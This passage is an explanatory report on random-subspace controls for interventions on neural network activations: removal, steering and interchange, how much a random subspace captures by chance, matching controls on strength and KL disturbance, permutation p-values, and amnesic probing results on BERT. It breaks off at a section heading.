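# Random-subspace controls for interventions on neural network activations and caches

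## What a random control is for

A random-subspace control is a comparison experiment in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers often suspect that a network stores certain information, such as the sentiment of a sentence, in a particular part of its internal state. They test this by altering that part while the network runs and observing the output. The control repeats the alteration on a part of the same size chosen at random. If altering the random part changes the output just as much, the original result is poor evidence that the suspected part stores sentiment.

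Many studies still skip the random control. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists missing baselines among the field's persistent faults. Its proposed test of whether a component is necessary for a behaviour includes removing random components of matched size.

### The internal state

Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes probabilities for the next token. The model computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, and at each layer and token position it produces a list of numbers called an activation. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, which is why the subject uses so much geometry. The dimension d may be a few hundred in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

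A transformer layer does not overwrite the activation it receives. It reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the update at layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (MLP output),

where attention moves information between token positions and the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms each position separately. One consequence that Elhage and colleagues draw is that no axis of the residual stream is special: one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave as before. A single number in the list therefore need not mean anything by itself, while a slanting direction that mixes all the numbers may mean a good deal.

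Attention also computes two vectors, a key and a value, from the residual stream at each token. The model stores them in the key-value cache and uses them when it produces later tokens. Because the cache also consists of vectors, researchers can intervene on it in much the same ways as on the residual stream.

A subspace is a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling, such as a line or plane through the origin or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Its rank, k, is the number of independent directions in it. The idea that a concept may occupy a subspace builds on the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to a direction and the activation's extent along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) writes the activation as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of concept directions. Barez and colleagues regard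 the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

Some concepts take several directions to represent. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. They averaged its activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among the averages.

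### Removal, steering and interchange

Let B be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. Then BBᵀh is the component of the activation h inside the subspace, and h − BBᵀh is everything else. Removal deletes the component:

h′ = h − BBᵀh.

Steering adds a fixed vector, here s times a direction v of length 1:

h′ = h + sv.

Interchange replaces the component by its value in h*, the activation from a run on another input:

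h′ = h − BBᵀh + BBᵀh*.

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* gives one formula that covers removal, steering and interchange along a single direction when the fixed offset is zero: h′ = h + (α′ − α̂)v, where α̂ is the current coefficient along v and α′ is the new one. Setting α′ to zero gives removal, setting it to α̂ + s gives steering, and taking it from the other input gives interchange.

For example, in three dimensions, let h = (2, 1, 2), and suppose researchers have learned from data that sentiment lies along v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The coefficient of h along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The other input has the activation h* = (−5, 0, 4), whose coefficient along v is −3, and the steering strength s is 3. The control direction, drawn at random, happens to be the third axis, along which h has the coefficient 2 and h* has 4.

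| Operation | Result along v | Distance moved | Result along the random direction | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | (0.8, −0.6, 2) | 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Steering | (3.8, 3.4, 2) | 3 | (2, 1, 5) | 3 |
| Interchange | (−1, −3, 2) | 5 | (2, 1, 4) | 2 |

The random direction is a fair comparison for removal and steering, at least in how far the activation moves. It is not a fair comparison for interchange, because the two inputs differ less along the random direction (the third axis) than along v, so swapping that component moves the activation less.

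### Why a changed output is weak evidence

Suppose the researchers remove v at some layer and the model no longer distinguishes praise from complaint. v may have carried sentiment, but other explanations also fit this result.

One way an intervention can change a model's output is through general damage. Training fits later layers to the kind of vector that earlier layers normally produce, and a large enough push in any direction gives them a different kind. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), an early study with a random-removal control, starts from the concern that any modification of a representation may lower performance, whether or not it removes information the task needs. Random interventions can have sizeable effects. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), swapping a single random direction between two inputs scored 0.583 on a measure of control over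 the model's answer, compared with 0.883 for a learned direction.

Another explanation is that directions are shared. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model encodes many more features than its activations have dimensions. Only d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, so the features can't all be perpendicular, and removing a subspace also removes part of every feature that isn't perpendicular to it. In the example above, if a second concept, say formality, lies along the first axis, removing v also cuts its coefficient from 2 to 0.8. Gurnee and colleagues warn, about their own removal experiment, that a subspace found through one set of features may also serve many others. They considered the risk smaller in their case because the character-count subspace is active almost all the time, which leaves less room for sharing.

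Replacing a subspace component may also change the output by activating a dormant pathway, one that has no effect in the network's normal computation. Makelov and colleagues identified this problem in 2023, and *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) discusses it. A random control gives little protection against it, because a search for directions that change the output may well find a dormant pathway that a random draw would miss. The learned subspace will then beat the control through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

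### Two hypotheses

The control tests the first of these explanations, damage. Under the disturbance hypothesis, the output changed because of how much the intervention altered the state and where, regardless of its orientation. Under the subspace hypothesis, the orientation mattered. To distinguish the two, researchers keep the amount and place fixed and draw the orientation at random. The effects of many such draws form the null distribution. If the disturbance hypothesis is right, the learned subspace's effect should look like another draw from that distribution.

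*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the arithmetic for a neighbouring case, in which the comparison is with networks whose weights are random. (The title recalls a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish.) Carried over to subspaces, the calculation is a matter of counting. If m of N random draws have an effect at least as large as the learned subspace, then

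p = (m + 1) / (N + 1).

If 3 of 100 random draws match or beat the learned subspace, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p is about 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.5 with one, no matter how far the learned subspace outperforms the random ones.

A small p counts against the disturbance hypothesis but doesn't rule out other explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general point that different nulls are used to test different questions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared steering vectors with several other directions of equal length. In a Llama model, the steering vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, while the alternatives, both random and structured, ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In a Qwen model, a random direction reached only 0.175, but the direction in which the prompt itself naturally moves the activation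 reached 0.612 when scaled to the same length. A random control alone would have made the two models look more alike than they are.

When removing a random subspace does as much harm as removing the learned one, Elazar and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that the model uses the property. This is a weaker finding than evidence that the model does not use it.

### What the control can hold equal

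The disturbance hypothesis concerns a disturbance of a certain amount at a certain place, so the quality of a control depends on how closely it matches the intervention in both. Researchers can match six properties.

| Property | What matching means | Rival explanation if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The same number of independent directions | Losing more dimensions does more damage |
| Layer | The same depth in the network | Some layers are more fragile than others |
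| Token position | The same tokens, for instance only the last | Some positions matter more for the answer |
| Operation | Removal against removal, interchange against interchange | Deleting, adding and replacing do different kinds of damage |
| Strength | The same size of change in the state or in the output | A bigger push moves the output further |
| Fitting effort | The same data and the same search procedure | A search turns up effective directions whatever they represent |

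A random control can easily match the intervention's layer, position, operation and rank. For edits to a model's weights, the number of edited columns is a counterpart to rank, and *DV-Lens* (2026) kept that number the same when it used random columns of the weight matrices as a control.

Strength is harder to match because it has no single measure. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, express it as a fraction c of the activation's length ‖h‖, so that steering becomes h′ = h + c‖h‖v. Their unscaled steering vectors had ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length across the Qwen3 models, so the same nominal setting was a different intervention in each. They were comparing models, but the same problem arises when comparing a learned vector with a random one in the same model.

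Vectors of equal length can disrupt the output by very different amounts, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested contrastive activation addition, which derives a steering vector from paired examples with and without a behaviour, against three kinds of control. The first matched the vector's length, and the second matched its disturbance to the model's output on unrelated prompts. The third controlled for fitting effort by keeping the examples and the extraction procedure but shuffling the labels, so that the resulting vector had no consistent meaning. The real vectors had a mean gain of 0.124 in the intended direction, while all three controls stayed near zero.

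Fitting effort deserves more attention than it usually gets. A learned subspace is found by a search, sometimes for the same effect that the experiment then measures. A random subspace is drawn without any search, so some of the gap between the two may reflect the search alone.

A study cannot always match a random control to the original intervention in every respect. In the three-dimensional example, interchange moved the activation by 5 along v and by 2 along the random direction. Researchers could scale the random change up to 5, but it would no longer be an interchange, because the new component would not come from the other input. They have to choose which measure to match, and readers need to know which one they chose.

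### Specific subspace, selective effect

When an intervention outperforms a random control, the result supports subspace specificity, the claim that the effect depends on the chosen subspace and would not follow from a comparable intervention elsewhere. Behavioural selectivity is a separate claim that the intervention changes the intended behaviour without changing others.

Suppose researchers use courteous and curt replies to learn a "politeness" direction in a model that answers customers' letters. Removing this direction cuts the share of polite replies from 90% to 15%, while removing any of 100 random directions of matched strength leaves it between 88% and 91%. The effect is therefore specific to the learned direction. But removing that direction also cuts the share of French letters answered in French from 95% to 40%, which none of the random directions does. The researchers have to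 measure the French replies to find this side effect, and testing more random directions would only confirm that the learned direction's effect on French is unusual too.

Removing a learned subspace may also look selective when almost any disturbance would spoil the ability being tested, such as long division, and leave the model's other abilities intact. In that case, removing random subspaces will look just as selective.

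Terminology varies across the literature. Barez and colleagues use "specificity" for what this report calls behavioural selectivity. They compute it by dividing the size of the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effect sizes on all tested behaviours, including the target.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) report a real case like the politeness example in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*. They learned a plane (rank 2) for each of five categories of request that a model should refuse, such as copyright violations and sexual content. They then removed one plane at a time and measured how much the model's preference between refusing and complying shifted. In Llama-3-8B, removing a plane shifted the preference by an average of 4.06 for its own category and 3.71 for the others, while removing random planes shifted it by 0.013. The Llama averages give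 a score of about 0.21 under the formula of Barez and colleagues, compared with 0.20 for equal effects on all five categories.

The random planes matched the learned ones in rank and layer but not in how much of the activation they removed, so some of the large gap may come from a difference in intervention strength. The learned planes also still contained the general refuse-or-comply signal that all five categories share, so wide side effects are unsurprising.

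In their character-count experiment, Gurnee and colleagues compared removing the learned subspace with removing a random subspace of equal rank, and split the results by what came next in the text. Removing the learned subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break.

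## What a random subspace does by chance

Sharma and colleagues matched their random planes to the learned ones in rank but not in how much of the activation they removed. The size of that mismatch can be calculated before running the experiment, because a randomly oriented subspace of rank k in a d-dimensional space contains on average a fraction k/d of any vector's squared length. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so removing a random plane eliminates about 2/4096, or 0.05%, of the squared length. The same arithmetic gives how closely a random direction resembles a learned one and how far a random interchange moves the output.

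### The k/d rule

An isotropic draw gives every orientation the same chance. Researchers fill a matrix of d rows and k columns with independent random numbers from a normal distribution, then orthonormalize the columns. The normal distribution works because the probability of a column then depends only on its length. The orthonormalized columns form the matrix B in the removal formula. The projector onto the subspace is P = BBᵀ, and Ph is the component of h inside the subspace.

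The average of P over all possible draws follows from symmetry. Applying one rotation to every draw gives back the same collection of draws, so the average, P̄, can't favour any direction. Only multiples of the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, have this property. Hence P̄ = cI for some number c. The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is k for every projector of rank k and cd for cI, so c = k/d. Projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once, which means that ‖Ph‖² = hᵀPh, and therefore

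average of ‖Ph‖² = hᵀP̄h = (k/d)‖h‖².

*Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) reaches the same result using Pythagoras's theorem, by adding the squared lengths of the projections onto k perpendicular random lines, each contributing 1/d on average.

The derivation holds for any h, so the result also holds for the average over a whole dataset, whatever the covariance of the data. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which affects how much the draws differ from one another but not their mean. If activations varied equally in every direction, each random subspace would hold exactly k/d of the variance. If they all lay on a single line, the share would follow a Beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2, which Bell (2026) gives for a single vector in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*. For small k, its standard deviation is about √(2/k)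 times its mean, or 71% of the mean at rank 4. Real activations fall between these extremes, so one random subspace may remove noticeably more than another.

Even so, a draw that removes a lot is out of the question. An exercise in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) bounds the probability that a draw holds at least β times its expected share of a vector's squared length, for β above 1, by

exp[(k/2)(1 − β + ln β)].

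At rank 4, the probability of ten times the expected share is at most about 1.5 in a million.

### Chance cosines

For a single direction, k = 1, the rule gives an average squared cosine of 1/d between a random direction and any fixed one. The cosine itself averages zero, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely, so its standard deviation is 1/√d, or 0.014 at d = 5120. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, an audit of steering experiments, measured a standard deviation of 0.0141 among 320 isotropic directions in Qwen3-14B, which has that width. Nine in ten of the cosines with the learned direction lay between about −0.022 and 0.024.

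Virtually every isotropic control direction is therefore almost perpendicular to the learned one. A cosine of 0.3 between them would be more than 21 standard deviations from the mean. If a learned direction outperforms a thousand isotropic draws, it has outperformed only nearly perpendicular directions, and the experiment doesn't show whether a direction 45 degrees away from it would do just as well.

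Whole subspaces also overlap by chance. A common measure of overlap is the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, which runs from 0 to 1. For two subspaces of rank k, at least one of them random, its expected value is again k/d. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted rank-4 subspaces from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by comparing its activations on the same text after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Subspaces from four subject areas had an average overlap of 0.513, 657 times the chance value of 4/5120.

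Ratios like this seem more impressive than they are because the chance value is so small. Nadaf also combined the subspaces into a rank-8 "persona" core and compared it with a core for writing style, which is a much stricter test than comparing it with a random subspace. The overlap of 0.182 is more than 100 times the chance value, but Nadaf takes it as evidence that the two cores are mostly distinct, since 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core.

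### Rank, operation and strength

If an activation has length 100 in a space with d = 4096, removing a random rank-4 subspace deletes a component with an average squared length of 4/4096 × 10,000, or about 9.8, so its length is typically about 3.1. Removing a learned rank-4 subspace that holds 20% of the squared length deletes a component with a squared length of 2,000, or a length of about 44.7. The learned removal therefore moves the activation about 14 times as far. Redrawing the random subspace won't close this gap, because by the bound above, the probability that a random rank-4 subspace holds 20% of this vector's squared length is less than 1 in 10¹⁷².

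Learned subspaces often hold more than their share of the variance, since principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance and a difference of means gives a direction along which the examples differ. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a direction fitted to annotated scores held between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance in five sets of representations. Random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%, and in every set the learned direction held more than any of the 500 random ones.

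With isotropic draws, fixing the rank and choosing full removal also fixes the average strength at k/d, so researchers can't match a learned subspace on rank, operation and strength unless it happens to hold about k/d. Nadaf acknowledges this problem in an experiment that removed the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning. The random control had the same rank, layers and operation but removed a far smaller part of the activation. The comparison therefore can't distinguish the importance of this particular subspace from that of any subspace the model uses heavily, and Nadaf did not run a control that could.

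The available remedies each give up something else.

| Control in the example | Rank | Distance moved | Departure from the learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random removal | 4 | 3.1 | Moves the activation a fourteenth as far |
| Random removal, scaled up | 4 | 44.7 | Reverses the component instead of deleting it |
| Random removal, higher rank | 819 | 44.7 | Takes a little of every feature |
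| Removal within high-variance directions | 4 | Depends on the variance there | May take out part of the learned subspace |

Rescaling uses a more general form of removal, h − αPh, which Sharma and colleagues also write down and in which α = 1 is full removal. To move the activation by 44.7, the random removal needs α of about 14.3, which turns the random component into −13.3 times itself. The activation then grows from 100 to about 108, whereas the learned removal shrinks it to about 89. Researchers could instead weaken the learned removal to α = 0.07, so that both interventions move the activation by 3.1. That compares two small changes fairly, but it no longer tests the effect of removing the whole subspace component.

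Raising the random subspace's rank leaves the operation unchanged. The subspace needs about 819 dimensions to hold 20% of the squared length, and at that rank the share hardly varies from draw to draw. But removing it also removes about a fifth of the squared length of every feature's direction, while removing the learned subspace doesn't affect features perpendicular to its four dimensions. Doing more damage than 819 random dimensions is therefore a demanding test, and a learned subspace that fails it may still be special.

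Drawing the control subspace from high-variance directions comes closest to matching the tested subspace in every respect. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of safety in models that take both images and text, removed the top four principal components of the activations. Its controls were components five to eight and four random directions. Components five to eight have high variance, so removing them helps to separate the effect of removing variance from the effect of removing the top four in particular. The match is only approximate because later components hold less variance. The study also found that the spread of the activations along a direction predicted the size of the effect of removing it, while the direction's accuracy at detecting harmful inputs did not. This is direct evidence that the comparison can be distorted when the control removes a different amount of variance.

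Four fixed components give only one control, which can't provide a null distribution. Researchers can get many controls by drawing random directions within, say, the top eight components, as Luo and colleagues did for steering vectors. The chance cosine is then much larger because there are fewer dimensions to draw from. Its standard deviation in eight dimensions is 1/√8, or 0.35, for any learned direction that lies in their span, and Luo and colleagues measured 0.338. Many of these controls therefore contain a good part of the learned direction and produce some of its effect. A sensible study would report both isotropic and high-variance controls, along with how far each one moves the activation.

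### What a random interchange transfers

Interchange moves the activation by the difference between two runs, Δ = h* − h. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, work out the effect of such a swap to first order, meaning for changes small enough that the output responds in proportion. They measure the output by z, the log odds of the answer that fits the other input over the answer that fits the current one. Let w be the gradient of z, the vector of its rates of change along each activation coordinate, evaluated at the midpoint between h and h*.

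Swapping a subspace moves the activation by PΔ and so changes z by wᵀPΔ. To average this over many pairs of inputs, Tanyel and Ayvaz define the matrix

M = average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ).

The mean effect of the swap is then tr(PᵀMP), where tr is the trace. For a projector, this equals tr(PM). Patching the whole state replaces all of h with h*, so P is the identity and the mean effect is tr M.

The result for random subspaces follows in one line. Averaging tr(PM) over isotropic draws replaces P by P̄ = (k/d)I, and so

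average effect of a random interchange = (k/d) tr M.

Patching a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional state has, on average, k/d of the effect of patching the whole state. With k = 4 and d = 4096, if patching the whole state raises the log odds by 8, patching a random subspace raises them by about 0.008 on average.

The effect shrinks faster than the distance. In this example, the random swap moves the activation about 1/32 as far as the whole-state patch but has only 1/1024 of its effect, because wᵀPΔ depends on the parts of both Δ and w that lie inside the subspace, and each part is about 1/32 of the vector's full length. So scaling up the random swap to move the activation as far as a learned one would still not give it a comparable effect.

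The effects of individual random subspaces vary around the average. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), in which the whole-state patch has an effect of 1. A random line in the plane has an average effect of ½, as the formula predicts, but the effects of single lines range from −0.207 to 1.207. Some swaps push the answer the wrong way, and others have a larger effect than the whole-state patch. Training can inflate the effect of a learned subspace by selecting from this range.

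Beating a random interchange of the same rank is therefore easy, at least where the first-order approximation holds. The effect of the whole-state patch is a more useful reference, and Tanyel and Ayvaz use it throughout. The formula also helps to spot odd controls. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a single random direction scored 0.583, far better than 1/d would suggest, while the learned direction scored 0.883. The score may have a chance level well above zero, the draw may not have been isotropic in the full space, or the response may have been far from linear. Each explanation would change how to interpret the gap of 0.3.

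### Equal length, unequal disturbance

Steering avoids the k/d problem because researchers choose the length of the vector they add. They can give a random vector the same length as the learned one without changing the operation. Vectors of equal length can still disturb the output by different amounts, because the model is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

Luo and colleagues measure the disturbance on prompts unrelated to the behaviour under study. They compare the model's predictions with and without steering by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and call the average κ. For a vector v of length 1, added at a small strength c,

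κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv.

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. The formula has no linear term in c because κ is zero without steering and can't be negative, so its slope at c = 0 is zero.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives F from two matrices, J and H. A small movement δ at the steered layer arrives at the final layer as Jδ, where J describes how the layers in between respond. H measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to movement at the final layer. F is the average of JᵀHJ over predictions.

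*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) interprets c²vᵀFv in terms of logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. For a single prediction, this quantity is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its current probability. If a vector raised every logit by the same amount, the variance would be zero and the predictions would not change, regardless of the vector's length.

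Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and steering raises one logit by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2. The variance of the logit changes is 0.04, so the formula gives a divergence of 0.020, and the exact value is 0.0199. If the logits move by 2 instead, the formula gives 2.0 and the exact value is 1.33. The approximation is accurate only for small steps. Bell warns against applying it to removals, which are often large steps, and reports that in Mistral-7B, removing the 128 directions to which the predictions were most sensitive changed those predictions by a divergence of just 0.06.

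Suppose vᵀFv is 4 for a learned vector and 0.04 for a random one. At equal length, the learned vector causes 100 times the disturbance, and the random vector would have to be ten times as long to match it. By the k/d rule, vᵀFv averages tr F/d over isotropic draws, which is the average sensitivity over all directions. A learned vector will therefore disturb the output more than random vectors of the same length do on average if it leans towards sensitive directions, and less if it leans towards insensitive ones.

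Measurements suggest that sensitivity is very uneven across directions. Bell estimated it from gradients and found that the top 128 of GPT-2 Small's 768 directions accounted for 56% of the total. For Mistral-7B the figure was over 99%, but this probably overstates the concentration because it comes from only 200 examples, which can span at most 200 directions. Wang and colleagues tested how this unevenness affects steering by comparing their method, which takes F into account, with a version that treats all directions as equally sensitive. For the same change in the target concept, the simpler version disturbed unrelated tokens more, by median factors of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B.

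*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) provides limited further evidence that logits are more sensitive to some directions than others. The study started from a steering vector v and either added a perpendicular vector of the same length or replaced v with a random vector of that length. The addition shifted the logits 27–53% less than the replacement did. But a random vector is almost perpendicular to v, so replacing v moves the activation about √2 times as far as the addition does. This difference in distance would make the addition's shift about 29% smaller even if the logits responded equally to every direction. Only the reductions well above 29% suggest unequal sensitivity.

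Luo and colleagues deal with the problem by matching κ instead of length. For each vector, learned or random, they search for the strength c at which κ falls between 0.09 and 0.11 on the neutral prompts, without looking at the behaviour they are testing. If s is a score for that behaviour and ∇s is its gradient, the change in the score is approximately

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv).

With κ fixed, a vector can have a larger effect only by changing the behaviour more for the same disturbance. Matching on κ suits the disturbance hypothesis better than matching on length, because the hypothesis concerns harm to the model's computation and length is only a stand-in for that harm. The match holds only for the chosen neutral prompts and the number of tokens over which the researchers measure κ (16 here), and a vector that looks mild on those prompts may be disruptive on others. A random vector in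 an insensitive direction may also need to be very long to reach the target κ, which takes it outside the range where the approximation holds.

### How many draws

Whichever way researchers match their controls, they can test whether the learned subspace stands out from the N random draws with the Monte Carlo p-value, (1 + exceedances)/(N + 1). An exceedance is a draw whose effect matches or exceeds that of the learned subspace, and the added 1 counts the learned subspace itself. If the learned subspace were just another random draw, its effect would be equally likely to take any rank from 1 to N + 1, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

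*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that leaving out the 1 inflates the false-positive rate. If researchers divide the exceedances by N and call the result significant at 0.05 or below, 20 draws give a false-positive rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. With 100 draws and a threshold of 0.01, the rate is 2/101, about double what it should be. The error matters more with many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. A search through thousands of directions or features in a network carries the same risk.

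Using several control families also raises the number of draws required. Luo and colleagues compare each steering vector with three families: isotropic directions, directions inside the top eight principal components, and vectors built from the original example pairs with some pairs randomly reversed. They then apply Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. With 100 draws per family, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, which becomes 3/101, or 0.0297, after correction. The result therefore can't reach 0.01 even if the steering vector beats all 300 controls. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 299 draws per family. Luo and colleagues used 320, for which the smallest corrected value is 3/321, or 0.0093.

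The correction may be stricter than necessary because Luo and colleagues require the vector to pass against every family, so a lucky result against one isn't enough. Testing each family at 0.01 would already keep the overall false-positive rate at or below 1%, and would require at least 99 draws per family.

Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* that a test's chance of detecting a real effect rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern as the number of draws, N, grows. At a threshold of 0.01, both 99 and 100 draws allow no exceedances, so the hundredth draw can only turn a significant result into a nonsignificant one. They recommend choosing N so that (N + 1) times the threshold is a whole number, which for 0.01 means 99, 199, 299 and so on. The loss from a poor choice is small but easy to avoid.

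This assumes that N counts subspaces. Nadaf drew one random subspace, saved it, and removed it during three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. The seeds changed only the training, so N is 1 and the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. Suppose the control's effect varies between subspaces with variance σ² and between training runs with variance τ². The average over R runs with one subspace then has variance σ² + τ²/R. More runs shrink only τ²/R, and more test prompts don't shrink σ² either. Nadaf describes the control as one draw repeated across training seeds.

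This is easy to miss because a "seed" may also set the random numbers that generate the subspace, in which case each new seed does give a new draw. In experiments that only run an already trained model, each new subspace requires another round of evaluation. In Nadaf's experiment, each would require another fine-tuning run, so a null distribution of 99 draws would require 99 fine-tuning runs.

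## Removing a subspace

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the network may never use it. In 2020, Elazar and colleagues developed amnesic probing to test whether the network uses this information. They removed this information from the activations and measured how much worse the network became at predicting words.

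### Amnesic probing

They studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words and has 768-dimensional activations. They intervened at the last layer, just before BERT converts an activation into a predicted word, and tested six properties, including parts of speech, grammatical roles and the names of people and places.

Elazar and colleagues chose the directions with iterative nullspace projection, which starts by training a linear classifier to predict the property. The classifier has a weight matrix W with one row per label, and it scores an activation h by computing Wh. The method then projects every activation onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors for which Wh = 0. The classifier now gives every activation the same scores, so it can't distinguish nouns from verbs. A second classifier trained on the projected activations usually can, because other directions also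 carry information about the property. The method therefore removes the second classifier's directions too, and repeats the process. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the newest classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common label.

Each round removes one direction per label, so the total grows quickly. Removing information about 41 kinds of grammatical dependency (a word's role relative to another word, such as subject or object) took 18 rounds and 738 directions. Elazar and colleagues used a control called Rand, which projects out the same number of random directions. They took the learned removal as evidence that BERT uses the property only if it did more damage than Rand.

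The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words that it could see in the input, which was 94% before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy after learned removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
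| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

For coarse parts of speech, removing the learned directions lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing random ones lowered it by 4. A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether BERT uses a property. For example, a probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered BERT's accuracy.

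The 87-point drop from removing dependency information is much weaker evidence than it appears, because removing 738 random directions also lowered accuracy, to 12%. Without this control, almost any set of 738 directions would have appeared important. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the words hidden, removing the dependency information took 820 directions, more than the activations have dimensions, and removing random directions left the same accuracy, 4.67%.

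A second control tested whether the procedure had removed more than the named property. Elazar and colleagues attached a vector identifying the correct label to each activation and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage. Accuracy recovered to 97% for coarse parts of speech but only to 74% for dependencies, so the 738 directions removed for dependencies also carried other information that BERT needed.

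### Replacing repeated projection

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the tests for dependencies and parts of speech. Their run of iterative nullspace projection needed 779 directions for dependencies and 765 for fine-grained parts of speech. In both cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the learned ones. Under the original decision rule, the results no longer support the claim that BERT uses these two properties.

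In a 768-dimensional space, 779 random vectors almost certainly span every dimension, so removing them deletes the whole activation, and no set of learned directions could remove more. Accuracy under this control was 4.67%, the same as in the earlier test with 820 directions, and is probably what BERT scores when it predicts the same word every time. The 779 learned directions can't all have been independent either, but they evidently did not span the whole space, so the experiment compared deleting nearly all of the activation with deleting all of it.

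Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested two gentler methods. Mean projection takes one direction for each label,

wᵢ = uᵢ − uᵣ,

where uᵢ is the mean activation for label i and uᵣ is the mean for the remaining labels, and projects all these directions out once. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also takes the covariance of the activations into account, and comes with a proof that it removes all linear information about the labels. Both methods needed only 41 directions for dependencies, 45 for fine-grained parts of speech and 12 for coarse ones.

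| Property | Repeated projection: learned / random | Mean projection: learned / random | LEACE: learned / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

The learned removal now does more damage than the random one for all three properties, but the damage is far smaller. Removing dependency information caused an 87-point drop in the original study, compared with 15 points under mean projection and 7 under LEACE, so most of the original drop was collateral damage. The effects on particular kinds of word support this. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech, repeated projection reduced accuracy on nouns by 16 points and on particles by 44, while mean projection reduced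 it by 5 and 0.

The random control has also become much easier to beat. Twelve random directions hold under 2% of an activation's squared length on average, and removing them lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The label test is stronger evidence for the new methods. With the correct labels attached, accuracy recovered to almost 97% for every property under both methods, but to only 87% for dependencies under repeated projection.

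### Low-rank subspaces that stand out

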